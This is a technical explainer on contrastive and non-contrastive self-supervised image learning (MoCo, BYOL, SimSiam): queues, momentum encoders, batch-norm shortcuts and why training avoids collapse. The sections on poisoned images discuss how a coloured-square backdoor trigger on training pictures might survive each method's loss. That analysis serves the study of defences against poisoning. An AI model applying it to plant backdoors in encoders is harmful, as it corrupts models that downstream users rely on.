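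He, Fan and colleagues compared MoCo with a memory bank and with in-batch negatives, using the same loss and a ResNet-50 for all three. Each method did better with more negatives. In-batch negatives did about as well as MoCo when there were few of them, but the batch could not exceed 1,024 images even on a machine with 32-gigabyte GPUs. With 65,536 negatives each, the memory bank reached 58.0% accuracy and MoCo reached 60.6%. The memory bank they tested was an improved version of the original, which scored about 54%.

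The 2.6-point gap is consistent with stale vectors hurting performance, but it does not show that stale negatives are the cause, because with a memory bank the positive is stale too.

A bank also grows with the dataset, while the queue stays the same size. He, Fan and colleagues trained MoCo on 940 million public Instagram images, for which a bank of 128-entry vectors would take about 480 gigabytes. Training passed over the images about 1.4 times, so most of the bank's entries would have been updated at most once. The features from this run were slightly better for object detection than those from ImageNet.

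In 2019, the results on object detection drew more attention than the 60.6%. MoCo's features beat those of a network trained with ImageNet labels on seven detection and segmentation tasks. They did worse on one other task, assigning every pixel of a photograph to a class.

### How many negatives are enough

Lengthening the queue sixteenfold, from 4,096 to 65,536 keys, raised MoCo's accuracy on ImageNet only modestly, from 59.0% to 60.6%. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) later trained the second version of MoCo on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with queues of several lengths. It reports accuracies of 76.8% with 256 keys, 77.0% with 4,096 and 76.4% with 65,536. The slight drop may be partly due to false negatives, which are keys that show the same kind of object as the query. With 100 classes, about 650 of the 65,536 keys are false negatives, compared with about 65 on the full ImageNet.

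Long queues can do worse on data other than images. *Exploring the Impact of Negative Samples of Contrastive Learning* (2022) found that too long a queue made training on sentences very unstable, and that results were best when the history in the queue was kept within a limited range. In *Additive Margin in Contrastive Self-Supervised Frameworks to Learn Discriminative Speaker Representations* (2024), Lepage and Dehak trained encoders to recognise speakers by voice. SimCLR had an error rate of 8.98% with 199 negatives per recording, and MoCo had 9.59% with 10,000. They had not tuned MoCo's settings, so this is weak evidence against the queue, but the extra negatives didn't guarantee a better encoder.

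A long queue makes it possible to choose among negatives. Wu and colleagues sort the keys by their similarity to the query and use only those in a middle band. They drop the most distant keys because they are too easy, and the closest because they may show the same thing as the query. The band has to narrow gradually during training, because the similarities mean little at the start and using a narrow band that early led to poor features. This selection raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points across MoCo and two methods with memory banks.

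### How batch normalisation gives the answer away

Batch normalisation, a standard part of ResNet-50, let MoCo's first encoders find the positive without learning much about the pictures. Its layers take each internal value, subtract the average over a group of images and divide by the standard deviation. When 256 images are split over eight GPUs, each GPU normally computes these statistics over its own 32 images, so the output for each image depends slightly on the other 31.

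If the same 32 images go to the same GPU for both the queries and the keys, a query and its positive carry nearly the same trace. The keys in the queue come from earlier batches and carry other traces, so only the positive matches the query. In a test without precautions against this, the encoder soon found the positive more than 99.9% of the time, but its features became worse for classifying ImageNet pictures.

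MoCo fixes this by shuffling the images before distributing them across GPUs for the momentum encoder, then restoring their order afterwards. The trained encoder gets the images in their original order. A query and its positive are therefore batch-normalised with different groups of images, so the batch statistics no longer identify the positive. The memory bank doesn't have this problem because its positives come from an earlier pass through the data.

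This also happens in supervised learning. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) describes a classifier whose training groups always contained exactly two images from each of 16 classes. The classifier learned to exploit the pairing and did badly on randomly composed groups. BYOL and SimCLR compute the averages across all GPUs. Some other methods use running averages from earlier steps for the network that receives no corrections.

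This shortcut is accidental, but the encoder uses it much as it uses the noise that He, Zha and Katabi add to images.

### MoCo v2

SimCLR's better results came partly from changes unrelated to where its negatives come from. Chen, Fan and colleagues added three of these changes to MoCo and called the result MoCo v2. They gave the projection head a hidden layer, added blurring to the alterations, and reduced the size of the weight updates smoothly instead of in steps.

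The new head made the largest difference. It raised accuracy from 60.6% to 62.9% at the old temperature of 0.07, and to 66.2% at 0.2, the best setting with this head. Without the hidden layer, 0.2 had been worse than 0.07. Blurring alone gave 63.4%, the head and blurring together gave 67.3%, and the smoother schedule raised this to 67.5%. SimCLR's stronger colour distortion added little.

The table compares the methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50.

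| Method | Batch | Negatives per query or anchor | Passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 256 | 65,536 | 200 | 60.6% |
| SimCLR | 256 | 510 | 200 | 61.9% |
| SimCLR | 8,192 | 16,382 | 200 | 66.6% |
| MoCo v2 | 256 | 65,536 | 200 | 67.5% |
| SimCLR | 4,096 | 8,190 | 1,000 | 69.3% |
| MoCo v2 | 256 | 65,536 | 800 | 71.1% |

At a batch size of 256, MoCo v2 also used less memory than in-batch training (5.0 gigabytes per GPU compared with 7.4) and took less time (53 hours compared with 65), because it backpropagates gradients through only one of its two encoders. In 2020, this allowed a laboratory with a single eight-GPU machine to reach results at SimCLR's level.

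The same experiments give a reason for caution about linear evaluation. The version with only the new head scored 2.8 points higher on classification than the version with only blurring, but did slightly worse when reused for object detection.

### MoCo v3

Chen, Xie and He (2021) dropped the queue in the third version of MoCo, described in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, because they used batches of 4,096 images and found that a queue added little at this size. The negatives are the other images in the batch, as in SimCLR, but a momentum encoder still computes their vectors. Each view serves once as the query and once as the key.

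MoCo v3 also has a predictor, a small extra network that follows the projection head on the query side only. The idea comes from BYOL. With a ResNet-50, accuracy rose to 73.8%, which Chen, Xie and He attribute mainly to the predictor and the large batch. They mainly studied the vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence. A mid-sized one reached 76.5% with the predictor and 75.5% without it, so the predictor helps but isn't essential.

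They also varied the momentum. Accuracy was 74.3% with a momentum of 0 and 76.5% with the best value, 0.99. In the first MoCo, a momentum of 0 had made training fail. This difference supports the original explanation that the slow encoder keeps the queue's keys consistent, although the two set-ups differ in other ways too. Without a queue, all the keys in a step come from the same version of the network, so they can't be inconsistent with one another. But the slow encoder still raised accuracy by 2.2 points, so it must also help in some other way.

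Large batches also made training unstable. In short runs, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 72.6% as the batch grew from about 1,000 to 2,000 images, then fell to 69.7% at about 6,000, where training seemed partly to start over from time to time. The problem was easy to miss because the final accuracy still looked respectable. Leaving the network's first layer at its random starting values improved stability, and it also helped SimCLR and BYOL.

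The ranking of the three methods depended on the network. With a ResNet-50, BYOL led with 74.3%, just ahead of MoCo v3 and well ahead of SimCLR at 70.4%. With the mid-sized transformer, MoCo v3 led with 76.5%, and BYOL and SimCLR both reached 73.9%. Differences in vulnerability between these methods could also depend on the network.

MoCo v3 has both a contrastive loss and a predictor, so it belongs to both the contrastive and self-prediction families. *A Study on Self-Supervised Pretraining for Vision Problems in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2024) treats it as a representative of each. MoCo v3's best accuracy, 81.0% with a larger transformer, dates from 2021 and is well below DINOv3's.

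### Where queues are still in use

Batches as large as SigLIP 2's supply plenty of negatives, but a queue is still useful when batches are small. Most of the recent examples come from specialised data. *Masked Topology Modeling for Self-Supervised Learning on Parametric CAD* (2026) trains on computer-aided designs in batches of 64, and its queue of 16,384 keys provides roughly 250 times as many negatives as the batch alone. *CoCoT-EEG* (2026) applies MoCo to recordings of brain activity and keeps the original queue length and momentum. *MoCo-AIS* (2026) uses a queue for ship routes, and *SEI-SHIELD* (2026) uses one to tell radio transmitters apart.

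*DiffusionPrint* (2026) adapts the queue to photographs that an image generator has partly filled in. It labels every stored vector as authentic or generated and uses only the closest vectors from the opposite category as negatives, which removes much of the false-negative problem. Researchers also still use MoCo v2 to test new methods. For example, *Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses it to test a way of selecting training examples, with queues of up to 65,536 keys.

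### Poisoned images in the queue

The keys of poisoned images enter the queue like all others. If 0.5% of the training images carry the coloured square, a queue of 65,536 holds about 330 such keys. Each key stays for 256 steps and serves as a negative for about 65,000 queries.

As in SimCLR, the loss pushes triggered pictures away from one another, which works against their clustering. It also pushes clean Rottweilers away from the poisoned keys, because most of those keys show a Rottweiler next to the square. The attacker depends on the association between the square and the breed, which this should weaken.

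A longer queue need not strengthen the effect, because ordinary and poisoned negatives increase in proportion and the poisoned keys' share of the push stays about the same. But it makes the effect steadier. In SimCLR with a batch of 256, a poisoned image would be the only poisoned one in its batch more than a quarter of the time, whereas MoCo's queue nearly always holds hundreds of poisoned keys.

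None of the studies found for this report isolates this effect. Saha and colleagues attacked MoCo v2 but did not vary the queue. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) tested MoCo with a single queue length of 4,096. The closest evidence is the same paper's test of SimCLR with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 images. The attack success rate stayed between 89% and 91%, so four times as many negatives made almost no difference. However, the attack used a trigger optimised for contrastive training, and a plain square might behave differently.

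He, Zha and Katabi found that MoCo and BYOL withstood their noise better than SimCLR. They credit the momentum encoder, which both methods have. BYOL has no queue, so a queue can't be necessary for this robustness, but it might still add to MoCo's. Testing this would require training MoCo twice on the same poisoned images, once with the poisoned keys kept out of the queue.

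## BYOL: predicting a slowly changing copy of itself

BYOL grew out of an experiment in which Grill and colleagues froze a network with random weights. They then trained a second network to take one view of an image and predict the frozen network's output for another view. In linear evaluation on ImageNet, the frozen network's features gave 1.4% accuracy, and the second network's features gave 18.8%.

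An accuracy of 18.8% is of little practical use, but it is an improvement, even though the frozen network contains no knowledge of what pictures show. That network's outputs depend on the shapes and colours in the view, so they vary from picture to picture. To predict them from a different view, the second network presumably has to detect what the two views have in common.

If training on a bad target gives a better network, that network could become the target for the next round, and so on. BYOL makes this process continuous by moving the target slightly towards the trained network after every training step. This brings back the danger of collapse, because the target could drift with the trained network towards giving every image the same output. A frozen random network doesn't have this problem, since it keeps giving different images different outputs.

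### One training step

The side that learns, called the online network, consists of an encoder, a projection head and a predictor. With a ResNet-50, the encoder outputs a vector of 2,048 numbers, the projection head reduces it to 256, and the predictor maps those to another 256. The target network has its own encoder and projection head but no predictor.

BYOL makes two views of an image. The online network processes the first and outputs a prediction p, and the target network processes the second and outputs a vector z. The loss is the squared distance between the two after scaling both to length 1:

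L = ‖ p/‖p‖ − z/‖z‖ ‖² = 2 − 2 cos(p, z)

The loss is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 2 when they are at right angles and 4 when they are opposite. BYOL then computes the loss again with the views swapped, so that the online network gets the second view and the target network gets the first, and adds the two losses.

For example, with vectors of two entries instead of 256, if the prediction is (3, 4) and the target's output is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is 0.08. If the prediction after the swap is (1, 0) and the target's output is (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the loss is 0.8. The total loss is then 0.88.

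Training lowers this total by changing only the online network's weights, with a stop-gradient on the target's outputs. The target's weights then move slightly towards the online weights, by the same moving-average rule as MoCo's momentum encoder. The momentum, which Grill and colleagues call the target decay rate, starts at 0.996 in their main runs, reaches 0.998 halfway through and ends at 1, so the target follows the online network more and more slowly and finally stops changing. After training, users keep only the online encoder.

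BYOL's loss for each image involves no other image, and images in the same batch affect one another only through batch normalisation. The loss would be exactly 0 if the encoder collapsed, giving every image the same output, but Grill and colleagues suspected that the predictor and the slow target together keep training from moving towards collapse.

### Accuracy in 2020

In June 2020, BYOL reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 trained for 1,000 passes through the data. The best earlier self-supervised method had reached 73.0%. Supervised training of the same network gave 76.5%, or 78.9% with a stronger recipe. DINOv3 has since far exceeded all of these figures.

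The shelter would care more about results with few labels. With 1% of the ImageNet labels, about 13 pictures per class, a fine-tuned BYOL encoder reached 53.2% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for SimCLR and 25.4% for a network trained on those labels alone.

BYOL's lead over SimCLR also varied across datasets, and its features seem to have been better mainly for telling similar categories apart. In linear evaluation, BYOL scored 67.8% on car models, compared with 49.3% for Grill and colleagues' reproduction of SimCLR, and 57.2% on bird species, compared with 42.4%. On the ten broad classes of CIFAR-10, BYOL scored 91.3% and SimCLR 90.5%, and on textures SimCLR was ahead by 0.2 points.

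### A formula with a switch for the negatives

SimCLR and BYOL look like quite different methods, but Grill and colleagues wrote both as cases of one formula. With the sign turned round so that lower is better, the loss for a view i with positive j is

L(i) = −2 S(i, j) + β · 2τ log Σₖ exp(S(i, k)/τ)

Here S is cosine similarity, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. The coefficient β sets the weight of the negatives. With β = 1, this is SimCLR's loss multiplied by 2τ. With β = 0, only −2 S(i, j) remains, which is BYOL's loss without the constant 2. BYOL therefore keeps the alignment term and drops the uniformity term, which spreads images out.

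The earlier example of a four-view batch, with a positive at 0.9, negatives at 0.1 and −0.2 and a temperature of 0.5, gives a loss of 0.27 with β = 1. If both negatives rise to 0.8, the loss rises to 0.97. BYOL's loss is 0.2 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the similarity to other images.

Two other choices in the formula are whether the vector for view i passes through a predictor and whether the vectors it is compared with come from the target network or from the online network itself. Grill and colleagues trained all eight combinations for 300 passes and averaged three runs of each.

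| Method | Predictor | Target network | Negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | yes | yes | no | 72.5% |
| BYOL with negatives | yes | yes | yes | 70.9% |
| SimCLR with target network | no | yes | yes | 70.7% |
| SimCLR | no | no | yes | 69.4% |
| SimCLR with predictor | yes | no | yes | 69.1% |
| BYOL without target network | yes | no | no | 0.3% |
| BYOL without predictor | no | yes | no | 0.2% |
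| Neither, and no negatives | no | no | no | 0.1% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy, so the runs in the last three rows failed. Training without negatives needed both the predictor and the target network, but adding negatives made both unnecessary.

Adding a target network to SimCLR raised its accuracy by 1.3 points. (The text of the BYOL paper gives 1.6, which doesn't match its own table.) A target network stops gradients from reaching one side and averages the weights over time. When Grill and colleagues used only the stop-gradient, SimCLR stayed at 69.2%, so the gain came from the averaging. This fits with MoCo v3, which also gained from a slow encoder even though it has no queue to keep consistent.

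In the table, adding negatives lowered BYOL's accuracy by 1.6 points, but those runs used a temperature of 0.1, the best value for plain SimCLR. At 0.3 or 1, BYOL with negatives reached 72.7%, about the same as the 72.5% it reached without them. It still reached 72.6% at a temperature of 10, where the loss pushes all negatives away almost equally hard. Wang and Liu had found that such an even push gives poor features in ordinary contrastive training. With a predictor and a slow target, it apparently matters little how the loss treats negatives or whether it uses any.

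BYOL's 3.1-point lead over SimCLR therefore comes from combining the predictor with the slow target, not from leaving out the negatives. Adding the predictor alone didn't improve SimCLR.

The SimCLR in this table has a larger projection head than the original and a rescaled loss, which the optimiser handles slightly differently. Without these changes, its accuracy after 300 passes was 67.9%. The paper's comparisons of batch sizes and image alterations use that weaker version, which explains some of the gap between BYOL and SimCLR there.

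### How fast the target should follow

The target decay rate covers the whole range from the frozen random network to a target that is simply the current online network.

| Decay rate at the start | Target | Accuracy after 300 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | random network, never updated | 18.8% |
| 0.999 | slow average | 69.8% |
| 0.99 | faster average | 72.5% |
| 0.9 | very fast average | 68.4% |
| 0 (throughout) | current online network | 0.3% |

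A rate of 0.99 averages over roughly the last 100 steps, or a third of a pass through ImageNet at a batch size of 4,096. If the target follows too slowly, the online network spends much of its training predicting an outdated and worse version of itself, but training becomes unstable if the target follows too fast. Training certainly fails at a rate of 0, but how badly is unclear, because an appendix to the paper lists 5.5% for what appears to be the same set-up. MoCo v3 trained well even at zero momentum, but it also uses negatives, which help prevent this failure.

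The best rate also depends on the batch size. For batches of 512 instead of 4,096, Grill and colleagues raised the starting rate from 0.996 to 0.9995. Eight small batches contain as many images as one large one, and 0.9995⁸ is about 0.996, so the target follows the online network at about the same speed per image.

Newer methods can be just as sensitive to momentum. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) trains a small vision transformer to predict the outputs of a moving-average teacher. When the network predicted only the teacher's last layer, accuracy rose from 42.1% at a momentum of 0.988 to 62.2% at 0.9996. When it predicted four layers at different depths, accuracy stayed between 66.6% and 67.8%. Early layers probably change less during training and so make steadier targets, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the benefit of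 having more to predict.

The slow target has outlasted the rest of BYOL's design. The DINO models also train a student network to match a moving-average teacher, but they avoid collapse by centring the teacher's outputs rather than by using a predictor. Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, describe newer variants that replace such mechanisms with explicit penalties. Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*, use this approach with a model of 7 billion parameters. Their loss includes terms that directly penalise collapsed outputs, but they still got their best results with a slow teacher, at a fixed momentum of 0.994.

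### Smaller batches

Because BYOL has no negatives, Grill and colleagues expected it to tolerate small batches better than SimCLR. They tested this by splitting each large batch into smaller ones and averaging the gradients before updating the weights. Each update still used 4,096 images, but SimCLR compared each image with fewer negatives, and batch normalisation computed its averages over fewer images.

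| Batch size | BYOL | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 72.5% | 67.9% |
| 1,024 | 72.2% | 67.4% |
| 512 | 72.2% | 66.5% |
| 256 | 71.8% | 64.3% |
| 128 | 69.6% | 63.6% |
| 64 | 59.7% | 59.2% |

When the batch size was cut to 256 images, BYOL lost 0.7 points of accuracy and SimCLR lost 3.6, although SimCLR's results at that size varied by several points between runs. At 64 images, BYOL's advantage over SimCLR had almost disappeared. Grill and colleagues attribute BYOL's decline to batch normalisation, which works badly with so few images. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020), which introduced another method without negatives, reports a drop of only 2.0 points at 64 images, so small batches need not harm training without negatives as much as they harmed BYOL.

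Chen and colleagues had already narrowed SimCLR's gap between large and small batches with a better update rule. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2023), in *Towards Democratizing Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, also narrowed it by tuning the learning rate and using a deeper projection head. At one fixed learning rate, SimCLR was about 4 points worse with batches of 256 images than with batches of 2,048, but the difference became much smaller once they chose the rate separately for each size. The gap between those batch sizes was 3.3 points with a two-layer projection head and 2.1 points with a five-layer one.

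*A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) goes further and calls it misleading to think that SimCLR and MoCo need large batches or memory banks. It cites work that got top results from SimCLR with batches of 256 images, and from MoCo with a queue of 256 keys, by tuning carefully and removing the positive from the sum in the loss. Removing the positive presumably helps because it eliminates a factor of 1 − p(j) from the total push on the negatives. This factor is close to zero when there are few negatives and the positive scores much higher than they do.

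BYOL's advantage with small batches was real under the settings of 2020, but it is a weak basis for a general claim about negatives.

### Weaker image alterations

The difference was larger when Grill and colleagues removed some of the random changes that turn an image into views.

| Alterations | BYOL | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.5% | 67.9% |
| Without blurring | 71.2% | 65.2% |
| Without colour shifts | 71.8% | 63.7% |
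| Without conversion to grey | 70.3% | 61.9% |
| Without either colour change | 63.4% | 45.7% |
| Crops only | 59.4% | 40.3% |

When random crops were the only augmentation, BYOL lost 13.1 points and SimCLR lost 27.6. Grill and colleagues attribute SimCLR's larger drop to the colour shortcut. But BYOL's online network has to predict the target's whole output. If that output also reflects the shape of a muzzle, an encoder that represents only colour will predict it badly, even though colour would have been enough to pick out the right photograph in SimCLR's task.

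Grill and colleagues suspect that the absence of negatives is one of the main reasons for BYOL's robustness. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it against the alternatives. Their plain SimCLR also lacked the predictor and the slow target, which accounted for BYOL's lead in the eight-way comparison. They don't report a crops-only run with negatives, a predictor and a slow target, which would show which of the differences matters.

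SimCLR also depends less on elaborate colour distortion than its worst rows in the table suggest. With random conversion to grey as the only colour distortion, its accuracy was still 63.7%. Bordes and colleagues likewise found that cropping and occasional conversion to grey gave SimCLR competitive features on several tasks.

In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) revisited the question with DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor. In one version, they applied the same random colour changes to all the views of an image. The network could then use colour to tell which views belonged together, as it can with crops alone, but it still saw more varied pictures. Trained on ImageNet, this version lost little more than a point. The main benefit of colour distortion for DINOv2 was therefore the extra variety, which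 a larger dataset can supply instead. The model reached 84.0% on ImageNet after training on ImageNet-22k, which is roughly ten times larger, with only fixed-scale crops and hidden patches.

Large drops may partly reflect unsuitable training settings. In the same study, Moutakanni and colleagues trained DINOv2 on ordinary ImageNet without colour changes, using settings meant for much larger datasets. Accuracy fell by 29.1 points, about as much as SimCLR's fell in 2020. With settings suited to the smaller dataset, the model reached 73.5%. Nobody seems to have retuned SimCLR and BYOL for crops alone, so the true difference between them could be well below the 14.5 points in the 2020 figures.

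Cropping is harder to replace. Sunagad and colleagues tested whether DINO-style features could match the same object part, such as a wing, across two pictures. The features scored 31.2 when the two training views came from different crops and 20.1 when both showed the same crop with different colours.

### What SimCLR can drop and BYOL has to predict

SimCLR training does little to make the encoder represent the muzzle once colour separates the positive from nearly all the negatives. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) proves that contrastive training has many local minima at which the encoder has discarded significant information about the image, even when the feature vector is easily large enough to hold it.

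In BYOL, a feature is useful if it helps to predict the target's output. For example, the output might have one entry for colour and one for shape. In a group of photographs with the same colours but two equally common shapes, the target might return (0.8, 0.6) for one shape and (0.8, −0.6) for the other. The best prediction from an online network that represents only colour is the direction (1, 0). Its cosine with either output is 0.8, so the loss is 0.4. If the network also represents shape, the loss can fall to 0. The loss is the same whether or not other photographs in the batch have the same colours.

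This pressure applies only to features that the target represents, and the target is just an average of earlier online networks. If both networks stop representing shape, the loss does nothing to bring it back. BYOL lost 13 points of accuracy when crops were the only augmentation, and in preliminary runs by Chen, Luo and Li, attaching a few random bits to each image spoiled its features too. BYOL has a reason to keep more features than SimCLR does, but it may still lose ones that a later user needs.

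Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision*, worked out which features survive in a much simplified version of BYOL. Their network is linear, the target equals the online network, and a formula sets the predictor. Every feature has a variance of 1 across images, and the alterations add a variance of σ² between views of the same image. Training discards the feature if

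σ² > 1/(4η) − 1

where η is the weight decay, a constant pull of all weights towards zero. With η = 0.2, for instance, the threshold is 0.25. Training keeps a feature that the alterations leave untouched, provided that η is below 1/4 and the starting weights are large enough. The result doesn't depend on whether the feature has anything to do with the content of the picture.

### Whether this helps BYOL to learn a trigger

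A coloured square that appears in both views of a Rottweiler picture is very stable under the alterations. By the reasoning of Wang and colleagues, BYOL should keep such a feature, while a square that random cropping often cuts off would be less stable and easier to lose. Their model can't settle whether BYOL would keep the square, because it gives all features the same variance across images. If a trigger is on only 0.5% of the training pictures, a network that ignored it would predict the target slightly worse on just those pictures.

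SimCLR's loss rewards learning the square more directly than BYOL's does, because the square helps SimCLR rule out negatives and BYOL has none. But SimCLR and MoCo also push poisoned pictures away from one another and from clean Rottweilers, which hinders the attacker, and BYOL doesn't. The first difference should make BYOL harder to poison and the second should make it easier, and we can't tell from the loss functions alone which effect is larger.

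It is equally unclear whether BYOL's tendency to keep additional features helps or hinders a backdoor. It makes the encoder more likely to represent the square, but a backdoor also requires the square to outweigh the rest of the picture. If the encoder represents both the square and the poodle in detail, the shelter's classifier may still have enough evidence of a poodle to get the breed right.

Cropping can also leave the square in the online network's view while the target's view shows only the dog. To predict the target's output, the online network then has to map a view with the square to the vector of a Rottweiler without one, which is the association the attacker needs. SimCLR and MoCo also pull such pairs together. But Saha and colleagues found that their attack failed when only one view of each pair contained the trigger, so these mixed pairs are probably not enough alone.

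## Why BYOL does not collapse

BYOL's loss does not rule out collapse, yet training avoids it. Researchers offered several explanations within months of BYOL's publication. The correct explanation also matters for poisoning, because whatever keeps the representations of ordinary images apart also acts on images with a trigger.

### Batch normalisation as hidden contrast

One explanation came out of a failed reproduction. The AI company Imbue's blog post *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020) describes an implementation that left batch normalisation out of BYOL's projection head and predictor. After ten passes over STL-10, the encoder reached 28.3% accuracy, about the same as an untrained one (28.8%). With batch normalisation in both the projection head and the predictor, it reached 57.7%. Layer normalisation, which uses only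 the values of a single image, didn't help (29.4%).

If all the images in a batch have nearly the same value, batch normalisation removes what they share and magnifies the small differences that remain. Imbue concluded that the other images in the batch act as negatives through their average. Its measurements fitted this explanation. Without batch normalisation, the average cosine similarity was 0.9999 both for two views of the same image and for views of different images. With batch normalisation, it was 0.88 for views of the same image and 0.27 for views of different images.

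The idea was plausible because batch normalisation had already leaked information between images in MoCo. But Imbue also found that BYOL could learn something without batch normalisation when trained with a different optimiser or some weight decay.

Richemond, Grill and colleagues (2020) tested the hypothesis on ImageNet in *BYOL works even without batch statistics*. When they removed every batch normalisation layer, BYOL's accuracy fell to 0.1%, while SimCLR still learned reasonably well. They then ran one batch through a normalised network, built the resulting scales and offsets into the starting weights, and trained without any normalisation, which gave 65.7% accuracy. They also tried replacing batch normalisation with two techniques that never compare images: group normalisation, which averages over parts of a single image's internal values, and weight standardisation, which rescales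 the weights. After 1,000 passes over the data, this version reached 73.9%, against 74.3% for ordinary BYOL.

BYOL therefore doesn't need hidden contrast from batch statistics. Richemond and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation mainly corrects badly scaled starting weights. Bad scaling makes BYOL's network hard to train and also gives it poor targets. The 73.9% run also had a different learning rate, weight decay and target decay rate, so the 0.4-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of batch statistics.

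### A predictor that keeps up with the target

Grill and colleagues had offered another argument in the BYOL paper. Suppose the predictor is always the best possible one. For a squared error, the best prediction is the average of the target's outputs over all the views that the online network maps to the same vector. Leaving aside the scaling to length 1, the remaining loss is a conditional variance:

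L = Σᵢ Var(z′ᵢ | z)

Here z is the online network's output before the predictor, and z′ᵢ is the i-th entry of the target network's output. Suppose z′ᵢ is +1 for half of the images and −1 for the other half. If z is constant, the best prediction of z′ᵢ is 0 and the average squared error is 1. If z distinguishes the two halves, the error can fall to 0. The lowest achievable error is the variance of z′ᵢ that remains once z is known. Discarding information from z can never lower this variance, so the loss does not push the online network towards a constant output.

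Constant target outputs would also reduce the variance to 0, but the target's weights only follow the online weights and are not trained to lower the loss. Grill and colleagues suspect that the target has to change slowly mainly to keep the predictor close to optimal.

To test this, they removed the moving average, so the target was a copy of the current online network, and changed only the predictor's learning rate.

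| Predictor's learning rate, relative to the rest | Accuracy after 300 passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 62.8% |
| 10 | 66.6% |
| 20 | 66.3% |
| Ordinary BYOL, with a slow target | 72.5% |

The best result reported in the paper's main text is 66.5%, so a predictor that learns faster replaces most of what the slow target does. The predictor has to learn faster than the layers that feed it. When the projection head also learned five times as fast, accuracy was only 20.5%.

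One result fits the argument less well. When Grill and colleagues used regression to compute the best linear predictor for each batch, accuracy was 52.5%, well below that of the predictor that merely learned fast. This doesn't refute the argument, because a linear predictor fitted to a single batch is limited, but it suggests that an optimal predictor is not quite the right goal.

### SimSiam and the stop-gradient

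*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, by Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He, drops the slow target. Their method, SimSiam, passes both views through the same encoder and projection head, with a predictor on one side and a stop-gradient on the other. It reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet after 100 passes over the training data. When Chen and He removed only the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, the network gave every image the same output, and accuracy was 0.1%. Both runs used the same batch normalisation, so it can't prevent collapse on its own.

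SimSiam also failed without the predictor (0.1% accuracy). Its loss has two halves, one for each direction of prediction, and the stop-gradient blocks the gradient through one side of each. Without a predictor, the gradients of the two halves add up to exactly half the gradient of the ordinary distance between the views. The stop-gradient then changes only the size of the steps, so training collapses just as it would without it.

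Chen and He suggest that SimSiam alternates between finding a target vector for each image, ideally the average output over all its views, and fitting the encoder to those vectors. Under this hypothesis, the predictor supplies the average, which a single random view can't. When they removed the predictor and used a running average of each image's outputs as the target, accuracy was 55.0%. But they say their hypothesis does not explain why collapse doesn't happen.

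The 0.3% reported for BYOL with an instantly copied target probably belongs to a different set-up, in which gradients flow through both sides. The appendix lists 0.3% for that set-up and 5.5% for an instant copy. This mislabelling would explain part of the apparent conflict with SimSiam's success, since SimSiam also fails when gradients flow through both sides.

But 5.5% is still far below the 67.7% that SimSiam reaches without speeding up its predictor. The two recipes differ in the optimiser, the batch size, the shape of the predictor and the normalisation of the projection head. BYOL's optimiser, LARS, rescales the steps of each layer, so it could change how fast the predictor learns relative to the rest of the network. Neither paper isolates the cause. The slow target is evidently not necessary, but it makes training less dependent on such details and seems to improve accuracy in long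 runs. In Chen and He's comparison, SimSiam was more accurate than BYOL after 100 passes (68.1% to 66.5%) but less accurate after 800 (71.3% to 74.3%).

### A model with two weights

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, studied linear networks, in which one can follow the weights exactly. In the smallest version, an image is a single number x with mean 0 and variance 1. Each view adds noise with variance σ², the encoder multiplies the view by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. Collapse means w = 0. If the target is an instant copy, the loss is

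L = ½ E[(p w x₁ − w x₂)²]

where the stop-gradient holds the second w fixed. With small training steps, equal learning rates and weight decay η, the weights change as follows:

dw/dt = w p (1 − (1 + σ²) p) − η w

dp/dt = w² (1 − (1 + σ²) p) − η p

The difference w² − p² shrinks in proportion to exp(−2ηt), so weight decay gradually makes the two weights equal in size. Setting w = p gives a single equation:

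dp/dt = p (p − (1 + σ²) p² − η)

With σ² = 0.25 and η = 0.15, the right-hand side is zero at p = 0, 0.2 and 0.6. At p = 0.1 it is about −0.006, so the weights shrink to zero. At p = 0.4 it is 0.02, so they grow towards 0.6, and at p = 0.8 it is −0.12, so they fall towards 0.6. In general, p goes to zero from any start below 0.2 and to 0.6 from any start above it. If η exceeds 1/(4(1 + σ²)), which is 0.2 here, only the collapsed solution remains. Wang and colleagues use a rearranged form of this threshold to decide which features survive.

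Without the stop-gradient, the encoder's weight follows a different equation:

dw/dt = −w ((1 − p)² + σ² (1 + p²) + η)

The bracket is always positive, so w shrinks to zero whatever the predictor does. When a prediction is too small, enlarging the encoder's output and shrinking the target both reduce the error. The stop-gradient prevents the target from shrinking this way. With the stop-gradient but no predictor (p = 1), the first equation becomes dw/dt = −(σ² + η) w, and w again shrinks to zero. The model therefore collapses when either component is removed, as SimSiam does.

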